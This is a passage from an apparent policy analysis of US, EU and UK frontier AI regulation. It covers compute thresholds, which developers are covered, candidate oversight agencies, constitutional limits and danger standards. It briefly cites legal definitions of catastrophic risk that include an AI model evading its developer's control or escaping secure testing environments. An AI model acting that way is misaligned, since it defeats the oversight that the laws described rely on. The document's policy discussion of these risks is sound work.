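| Laboratory: 3 × 10^26 operations, $10 million revenue, $4 billion a year on AI research | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered | Covered |
| Retail group: 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $40 billion revenue, none of it from AI, $300 million a year on AI research | Heavier duties | Basic duties | Not covered | Covered |
| Specialist: 1.2 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion AI revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

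The laboratory is the worst omission. It spends far more on AI than the retailer, but the states would put the heavier duties on the retailer. The FRONTIER Act would treat both lightly, because a developer counts as "large" only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. Requiring either test instead of both, as Anthropic's framework does, would fix the omission.

A spending test also needs a careful definition of spending. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company spending just above $1 billion could escape some duties by testing its models less. Excluding this work would remove that incentive, but it would give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

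### Working out a model's compute

Developers can estimate training compute with a standard formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Predicting each token of the training text takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

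For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

This is 20% above the American threshold. If the developer had used 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25, just below it.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and for these the formula uses the number of active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model activates 100 billion at a time, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The state laws would not cover it, but it would be slightly above the EU's threshold and Anthropic's. It would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. An outsider can therefore learn little about a model's legal status from its advertised size, and developers often keep the other figures secret.

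The formula also leaves out most reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training adjusts it towards the successful attempts. Generating those attempts takes computation that the original count of training tokens doesn't include. The state laws do count reinforcement learning, along with fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. A model that finished its initial training at 9.6 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold after another 5 × 10^24, perhaps months later, so the developer has to keep a running total. SB 53 does not specify whether that total includes abandoned runs or the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A drafter should settle both points, because they could determine whether the law covers a model near the threshold.

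No training threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. Many models give better answers if they can first reason at length. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer and 2 × 10^17 for a million tokens of reasoning. The longer reasoning might solve a problem that the short answer gets wrong, but the model's training compute stays the same.

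### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^26 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would then miss models as capable as the ones it was written to cover. At that rate, Anthropic's lower threshold would stay useful for about two years longer than the states' threshold.

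A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As companies train larger models, 10^26 operations may become routine, and the law would then cover models no longer near the frontier. Critics made both complaints about SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to a review of state legislation by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

None of the three states can quickly correct its threshold. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes each year but cannot make them. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in January 2028. Its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but an agency normally cannot use such a general power to change a number in the statute. Illinois will wait until January 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.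 If efficiency improved threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Governor Pritzker signed the law would take about 6.5 × 10^24 by then.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the compute and financial thresholds by rule, but only upwards. This limit is strange because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and could publish a finding that one was too high without having the power to lower it.

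In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Anthropic's framework proposes that an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year. It adds that a test based on capabilities may make sense later, if the computation needed for dangerous models falls. But it doesn't settle whether the agency itself could change the criteria.

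A statute could combine the better parts of these schemes by starting at 10^25 and letting the agency move the threshold between, say, 10^24 and 10^27 after public comment. It could also borrow the FRONTIER Act's rule that a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which would give companies time to prepare. Because the legislature would set the limits, the agency could not extend the regime to every software company or exempt everyone.

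### Internal models and open weights

The state laws cover a developer before it releases anything, because they define developers by training. SB 53 applies once a company has started a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Large developers must also address internal use of their models in their safety frameworks and send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state.

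A developer must publish a report about a particular model only once it deploys that model to others, so it could use a model internally for a year, perhaps to help build its successor, without publishing a report on it. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use to the government, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but it also ties the public report to deployment. Anthropic's framework would require a public risk report at least every six months, covering all the models a developer offers to others and any "substantially riskier" ones it uses internally. That would close most of this gap, although the developer would decide which models counted as substantially riskier.

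It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only internally. Its duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the European market. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty itself, excludes some purely internal uses but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A drafter who wants to cover internal models should say so in the operative text.

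Releasing a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, lets other people run and alter the model on their own computers. SB 53 counts this as deployment because its definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and a public computing consortium, but has no general exemption for open models. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment, which is sensible because a model that was safe behind a company's filters may not be safe without them. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

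The voluntary federal framework would reportedly exclude open models. This is hard to defend as safety policy, because the case for checking a model before release is, if anything, stronger when its weights will be public. A company can withdraw a closed model if later tests reveal a danger, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Fine-tuned models

Suppose a small company downloads an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it with another 10^22. The result is still a frontier model, because the legal total includes the original training. Under the California and New York laws, however, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. The small company has not, so the laws do not cover it.

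The same wording creates a loophole. One company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and publish it, and an unrelated company could add 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company would have used 10^26 itself, so the model would have no frontier developer. The definitions in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act leave out the words about the developer's own use of computing power. They could cover the company that finished the model, but read literally, they might also cover the small fine-tuner.

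The European Commission offered a better answer in its guidelines of July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This would cover the company that added 6 × 10^25 operations but not the one that added 10^22. A fraction of training compute is still a crude measure, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. But an agency could designate such a modified model without asking everyone who adapts an open model to register.

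### Foreign and divided companies

A state's law can apply to developers based elsewhere. New York's law covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and Illinois has a similar test. New York's law would therefore apply to a French or Chinese company that sells access to its model there. It seems the law would also apply to a foreign company if a New York firm ran the company's open model on the firm's own servers. However, collecting a fine from a developer with no assets in the United States would be difficult.

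Officials would also struggle to check the compute and revenue of a foreign company that did not cooperate. Disclosure statements help a little. New York and Illinois require large developers to file them and to name their main owners, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed, so a competitor or journalist could notice a missing name. A drafter could also require any developer that sells access to its models in the state to appoint a local representative.

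A company could split in two to stay below a revenue threshold. The states have mostly prevented this by adding together the revenue of all companies under common control, whether the control is direct or through intermediaries. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a court that read it literally might not count a subsidiary that its parent owned directly. Congress could fix this by copying SB 53's definition.

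Adding up the revenue of two related companies does not stop them from dividing the training so that each stays below 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois address this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. SB 53 has no such definition, and the FRONTIER Act refers to an "entity". A drafter should apply the rule on affiliates to compute and spending as well as revenue, and use New York's wording to cover companies that cooperate without a common owner.

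### Do thresholds protect the largest companies?

Fortune reported that smaller and open-source developers fear that rules worked out between officials and a few dominant firms will entrench closed, "government-approved" models. The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small companies. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said that linking coverage to substantial research spending keeps the bill focused on a few companies and away from startups.

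This mostly answers worries about the cost of compliance. A startup that builds on another company's model has no duties under these state laws. A company that trains its own frontier model has only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million, and by then it should be able to afford a safety framework and an annual audit. Duties still jump sharply at that line, where a company with $501 million in revenue has the same duties as one with $50 billion. The FRONTIER Act's two tiers make the jump smaller, which is a good reason to copy its structure even if some of the numbers need adjusting.

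The reply is weaker on the value of official approval, because exempting small developers from the duty would leave them with no test result to show a hospital or bank that might prefer a government-tested model. A regime could let them volunteer for the same tests at an affordable price, and forbid agencies to treat the lack of a test as evidence that an exempt model is unsafe.

Newsom raised the opposite concern when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). California's legislature accepted part of this argument in SB 53, which acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

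Lowering every threshold enough to cover a dangerous model from a small company would also burden hundreds of harmless companies, and would make the complaint about barriers to entry much more convincing. It would be better to let an agency designate a particular model below the thresholds when it has evidence of a dangerous capability. The agency would give its reasons in writing and allow the developer a quick appeal. None of the three state laws gives an agency that power, so a small company with a dangerous model could lawfully ignore those laws until a legislature acted.

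## Who does the overseeing

No US statute puts a federal agency in charge of frontier developers. Congress has to create an office, or give an existing one new powers, before an official can change a compute threshold or designate a model as dangerous. The table compares four bodies that Congress could set up or strengthen with two that already have legal powers over the same companies.

| Overseer | Legal authority today | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
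|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department office built on CAISI | None to compel a company | Staff already evaluate frontier models | The president controls the department | Months after a statute passes |
| New expert agency | None | Would have to recruit | The president could dismiss its heads, but a wide remit makes capture by one industry harder | About a year after a statute, if it inherits staff |
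| Bank-style federal charter | None over AI | Would have to recruit | Depends on the agency that grants charters | Similar to a new agency |
| Industry self-regulatory body | None | Could pay industry salaries | Members fund it | Needs a statute and a supervising agency first |
| State offices and attorneys general | Yes, under state laws | Experienced litigators, few AI specialists | Outside the president's control | Already exist |
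| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the European market | Technical staff and a panel of independent scientists | Part of the European Commission | Already exists |

### An office in the Department of Commerce

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. A year later, Congress still had not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A later secretary could therefore rename it again or close it without asking Congress.

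In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who led the drafting of the FRONTIER Act, released a much longer discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It made CAISI the lead administrator of the safety rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). LawAI noted that the draft would also move CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and give it a "quasi-regulatory role". NIST develops measurements and voluntary standards, and companies cooperate with it partly because it cannot punish them. The draft's CAISI provisions would have expired after three years, according to the Cato Institute, so a developer could have hoped to wait until they lapsed.

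As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its drafters split it into 11 bills to avoid this. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which does not mention CAISI.

A separate draft from the House Science Committee (2026) covers the technical centre. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, acting through an Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. A later committee amendment would give the centre a director within three months. If Congress passed both this and the FRONTIER Act, one under secretary would oversee the staff who test models, while another would hold the legal powers. The FRONTIER Act has no clause letting the regulator use the centre's staff. Without one, which Congress could easily add, the regulator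 might spend its first year hiring people the same department already employs.

Two other plans would also rely on existing federal bodies. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, according to the National Law Review. NIST normally writes standards for others to adopt, so her plan also needs an enforcer. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump's June executive order assigned a classified process for measuring models' capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Those agencies know more about cyberattacks than a civilian office would, but outsiders could not easily check their classified judgements.

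### Who is in charge under the two House proposals

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. Every frontier developer would publish a report when it deployed a model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed private verifier.

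The bill text that Trahan's office published divides the government's role in oversight among several officials. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order restricting a model. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but could reject the advice. The US attorney general would sue for penalties, and any state attorney general who opted in could also sue.

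The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Senate confirms all the other under secretaries of commerce. The article attributes the difference to a quirk of naming, because the June draft gave most of these duties to a CAISI director whom the Secretary would also have appointed. The difference may be accidental, but someone the article calls one of the world's most important figures in AI regulation could take office without a public hearing. The sponsors could require confirmation by adding one sentence. Confirmation can take months, however, so the bill would also need to provide for an acting head.

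Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent, with civil penalties for violations. The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Someone outside each company would check its work, and states could adopt stronger protections.

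The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises strong government oversight but does not name the agency that would provide it. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the committees of jurisdiction. That is a reasonable stage for a bill, but the choice of agency affects most of the other choices in it. For example, an emergency power would work quite differently depending on whether a scientist at NIST, a cabinet secretary or a judge held it.

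### A new agency or a federal charter

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress should create a new expert agency. They use the term "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government applies laws written for other industries to a new technology. AI companies train their models on data from the web and brokers, run them in the cloud, and reach customers through browsers and app stores. They say Congress never properly regulated those markets, so rules for a few frontier developers will leave much of the problem unaddressed. Their agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, and also protect competition and personal data.

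Their example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed a code of fair practice for computerised records. The following year Congress applied it, but only to federal agencies. For the private sector it passed narrow laws, including one on video rentals after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to cover the rest with its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. This history is a warning that a temporary arrangement can last for decades.

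A wide remit would also help with frontier safety. An agency that supervised cloud providers could check a developer's claims about training compute against the provider's records. Five AI companies would find it harder to dominate an agency that oversaw thousands of firms in several industries.

But the privacy example also counts against the proposal. If Congress has failed for 50 years to pass a general privacy law, attaching frontier safety to one could delay both. Some incoming House committee leaders have already lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues, and a new agency would threaten more jurisdictions. Setting up the agency would probably take less time than agreeing to create it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, partly because it took over staff and powers from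 older regulators. Congress could start with an office in Commerce and require in the statute that the office move to a new agency later.

The idea of a federal charter comes from banking. A company cannot operate as a national bank until the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, has approved its managers, capital and business plan. Examiners then visit regularly and can order the bank to correct an unsafe practice before anybody loses money. Under a similar charter for AI, a company would have to show that it was fit to train a frontier model.

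The National Law Review lists a charter among the Democratic proposals but gives no details. A charter requirement would need a transition period, or every existing developer would be operating illegally on the first day. It would also need measures for examiners to apply, comparable to the capital ratios and loan records that bank examiners use. Without such measures, an AI examiner would have to rely on personal judgement to decide whether a company could exist, and a president could abuse that discretion.

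### How FINRA works

Demis Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and themselves. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

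FINRA regulates its own industry, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it throughout.

1. **Membership.** Federal law requires broker-dealers to register with the SEC, and nearly all that deal with the public must also join FINRA. An applicant has to show that it has qualified managers, enough capital and a system for supervising its staff.
2. **Rules.** FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Most important rules take effect only if the SEC approves them. The SEC can also amend or delete FINRA's rules itself.
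3. **Examinations.** FINRA examines firms on a schedule that depends on their risk, and makes extra visits after complaints. Its staff can demand records and testimony from members. The SEC inspects FINRA and can examine the firms directly.
4. **Discipline.** FINRA's enforcement staff bring a case before a hearing panel, which usually includes two people from the industry. It can fine or suspend a firm or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

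The threat of expulsion makes the body's other powers effective, because an expelled firm generally cannot keep dealing with the public. An AI company that left a voluntary body, however, could continue as before.

| What FINRA relies on | Do frontier developers have it? |
|---|---|
| A large body of federal law to enforce | No |
| A government agency that approves its rules and hears appeals | No |
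| A legal duty to join | No, but a statute could create one |
| Thousands of members | No, there are about five |
| Routine records that reveal most violations | Partly; compute and security logs exist, but tests for the worst risks are immature |
| Members who can pay for it | Yes |

Congress could provide the missing law and supervisor, but there would still be only a few companies to regulate. If five members paid equal shares, each would provide 20% of the regulator's income, so the regulator could hardly afford to expel one. Impartial disciplinary panels would also be hard to form. FINRA can find two people from firms with no stake in a case, but a panel judging OpenAI might have to include someone from Anthropic or Google, who would have a commercial reason to punish a rival or a shared interest in leniency.

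The better argument for Hassabis's idea is that a private body could match industry salaries more easily than a government department and could revise technical methods quickly. But if that body needed an agency's approval for every binding rule, Congress would still have to build the agency. Khan observes that a government team could assess about five developers directly, which makes the private body harder to justify.

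Ramzanali and Lenhart quote two sceptical judgements of self-regulation. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks it can be a small part of a wider framework but cannot replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC supervising it. That claim is contentious, and unsurprising from Better Markets, but nobody in the debate has explained why the model should work better with five members than with 3,000.

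### State officials and the EU AI Office

State officials already have the legal powers that federal bodies lack. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and New York's AI office can draw on its parent department's experience examining banks and insurers. The president cannot dismiss these officials. But most state attorneys general are elected, and a case against a famous AI company would attract a lot of attention.

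The FRONTIER Act would give them a share in federal enforcement. The Trahan FAQ defended the same feature in the June draft by saying that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", and cited the Clean Air Act as a model.

The July bill only partly achieves this. If the US attorney general sues over the same violations as a state, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. It resumes only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file its own case and settle it cheaply. A court would probably treat a final judgment approving that settlement as a binding resolution, so the state could not resume its case. States also could not enforce an emergency order, since the bill leaves that to the US attorney general.

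The EU AI Office is further along. The European Commission set it up in early 2024, and since enforcement began in August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and other countries could easily copy this feature.

The office is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's own AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so it is not politically neutral. It can protect Americans indirectly if a developer makes the same safety changes everywhere, but it can do little about a model that a company keeps out of Europe. Congress could learn from the timetable, because the office took about two and a half years to get from creation to full powers, even though the law was already under negotiation when it opened.

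### What US law allows

For 90 years, Congress could protect a regulator from politics by making it a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason. The Supreme Court largely ended that option on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

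The Court's reasoning would cover almost any AI regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies in federal court as executive power, and the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. An AI commission that did none of these things would fall outside the ruling, but it could only give advice.

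The Federal Reserve is an exception. The Congressional Research Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding Fed governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let a governor argue her case. Neither reading would help an AI agency, which would have no historical link to the early national banks.

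The Court did not decide whether a president could directly dismiss an official appointed by a cabinet secretary, such as the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. This may not matter much in practice, because the president can dismiss the Secretary. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the Court had cited no exception for civil-service protections, though other precedents still support them. If those protections weakened, a president could also dismiss the scientists who produced an unwelcome test result.

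Congress can still require Senate confirmation, impose procedures, demand a quorum and require more than a simple majority for important decisions. These requirements would restrain a president who wanted to use the regulator, but some would help a president who wanted to disable it. Suppose a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act, and the president's party held three seats. The president could not use it against a company without at least one vote from the other party. But the president could stop it from acting at all by dismissing the other two members and not replacing them.

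A different doctrine limits the power Congress can give a private body. Courts generally allow a private organisation to help write and enforce rules if a government agency has real authority over it. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law giving a private authority power over horse racing, because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power about six weeks later, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023. Courts have since disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers. In a 2024 case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A law creating an AI version of FINRA should therefore let the supervising agency rewrite the organisation's rules and review any serious penalty before it takes effect.

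The third constraint, which applies to every federal regulator, is that judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, and a court then checks that the agency stayed within that power and had good reasons.

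A drafter can largely deal with *Loper Bright* by listing the terms that the agency may define. The FRONTIER Act does this for "substantial modification", although it cites the definition by letter when the definitions are numbered. A court would probably see what Congress meant. The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk", the test for an emergency order, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, but it doesn't expressly let any official define "impending". If the Secretary restricted a model that might help someone build a weapon in six months, a judge would decide whether that risk counted as impending.

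### Capture and political use

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, can happen without bribery. With about five frontier developers, most people who understand the newest models work for one of them or hope to. Officials also depend on these companies for information about unreleased systems. Officials who hear from the companies every day that a rule is impractical may come to believe it.

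The FRONTIER Act has detailed safeguards against this, but nearly all of them apply to the private verifiers. A verifier must prove its independence from the industry and disclose its funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers were still independent. The bill has no special rules for the Under Secretary's staff. Ordinary federal ethics law would apply to them, but it was not written for an office whose employees might hold millions of dollars in shares of the companies they supervised.

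A president can also use AI regulation to reward friends or punish critics. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use the term "presidential regulation" for restrictions the White House imposes without a new statute or the normal rulemaking process. As Ramzanali and Lenhart summarise their argument, such restrictions are less transparent, accountable and stable. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Even if the decision to impose them was right, other companies could learn little from it about what would be allowed next time.

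The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable. The Secretary would have to give reasons in writing and notify Congress within three days, and a company could challenge a final order in court.

This protection has two gaps. First, it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An administration could give some other reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and the company would have to persuade a judge that this was a pretext. Second, the Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so a president who wanted a model stopped could order the Secretary to begin the procedure and dismiss one who refused. The written findings would at least give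 a court something to examine.

It is hard to protect a regulator from both the industry and the president by changing who controls it. Making it more independent of the president could leave it more open to industry influence, and *Slaughter* rules out most of that independence anyway. Having several enforcers seems more promising. A company might win over one federal office, and a president might control it, but neither could easily control the attorneys general of California, New York and Texas at once.

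### A clause that names the overseer

The testing rule drafted earlier does not name an agency. The following text would name an office in the Department of Commerce, the quickest federal option.

1. This Act creates an Office of AI Security in the Department of Commerce. CAISI's staff, contracts and records transfer to it on the date of enactment.
2. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent. Until the Senate confirms a director, the Secretary may name an acting one from the technical staff, for at most 210 days.
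3. The Office may define by rule the terms "frontier model", "substantially modified" and "loss of control", within the limits of this Act.
4. The Office must publish a record of any contact from the White House, a member of Congress or a covered developer about a pending order, within three working days and with redactions only for security or trade secrets.
5. The director and senior staff may not own shares in a covered developer while in office, or work for one within two years of leaving.
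6. A state attorney general may enforce this Act in federal court. A federal case suspends a state's case only while the federal government pursues it diligently, and a settlement ends the state's case only if the court finds the settlement adequate.

Clause 5 would make recruitment harder, because many of the best candidates own shares in AI companies. Congress could give them a year to sell and let them defer the tax. Clause 6 borrows the idea of diligent prosecution from the Clean Air Act, which blocks private lawsuits on the same condition. Clause 4 would make quiet pressure riskier for whoever applied it, though a president could still give an order and might claim executive privilege over some of the records.

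The statute cannot make a president nominate a director. If the post stayed empty after the 210 days, states could still enforce the duties in the statute itself, but they could not write the missing rules. The statute would therefore need its own interim standard for how dangerous a model may be.

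## What counts as too dangerous

In November the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risks society should accept, whereas American legislators have mostly left that decision to AI companies.

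A legislature can write a danger standard in three ways. It can make each developer follow its own safety framework, tell an agency to set common levels, or require the developer to prove through a structured argument, called a safety case, that its model is safe enough. All three start from a definition of the harm.

### How California and the EU define the harm

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", the frontier model must materially contribute to the harm, and the harm must come about in one of three ways.

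- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition fixes how large the harm must be but not how likely. A model with a 1% chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people has an expected death toll of 0.6, while a model with a 0.01% chance of causing one that kills a million has an expected death toll of 100. Both risks are catastrophic under SB 53 if they are "material", but the statute sets no probability at which a risk becomes material.

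That hardly matters in a disclosure law, where the definition mainly determines what a company must assess and report. It would matter much more if the definition determined whether a company could release a model. New York's legislature tried a similar rule in 2025, when its first version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The replacement made the law more specific and dropped the prohibition.

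The EU AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which is much broader than California's "catastrophic risk". It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affect the European market and can spread widely. The effect may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a model that manipulated millions of voters could pose a systemic risk in Europe without posing a catastrophic risk in California.

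The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the Act, makes this more manageable. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define tiers of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and not proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. Europe therefore has a version of the rule that New York dropped, but the developer first defines "unacceptable" and the AI Office has to challenge that definition.

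### Enforcing a company's own framework

Enforcing the developer's own safety framework requires the least from a regulator. If a company promised to run a test before release and didn't, a lawyer could prove the violation from its records. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies even for breaking the voluntary public commitments they made at the White House in September.

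This approach fails when the promises are weak or the companies have promised different things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement risks but left long-range autonomy for further research. Google DeepMind's treatment of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was exploratory. Google's latest *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is still based on capability levels that Google identifies for itself. An agency enforcing these frameworks would hold the two companies to different rules for the same danger.

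Some promises are also too vague for anyone to show that they were broken. DeepMind's process for releasing models was meant to keep remaining risk at "acceptable levels", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The framework did not specify the security measures for each level because the company expected them to change substantially. That is a sensible engineering reason, but the missing detail leaves a court with little to enforce.

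METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a template framework that developers can adapt, including a method for determining when risks become unacceptable. METR based the template mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, but did not guarantee that it complied with either. In a later version, METR added that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels, so a company could follow the template fully and still pose risks that METR considers unacceptable.

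### Common levels and the hazard scale

Common levels would put all companies under the same rules. In a September letter, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell released a plan along these lines on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would develop standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape secure testing environments. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a covered model. Cantwell was right to list escapes separately, because an inspector can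 establish whether a model escaped its testing environment without predicting what it might do next.

Her plan is an outline built on six principles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), so NIST would still have to decide how much capability is too much. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws. The coalition wants states to remain free to set stricter rules. That freedom seems especially valuable for a danger standard, because if NIST set the threshold too high and federal law overrode state laws, no stricter standard would remain.

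*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline published in November, proposes common levels in more detail. It would have NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

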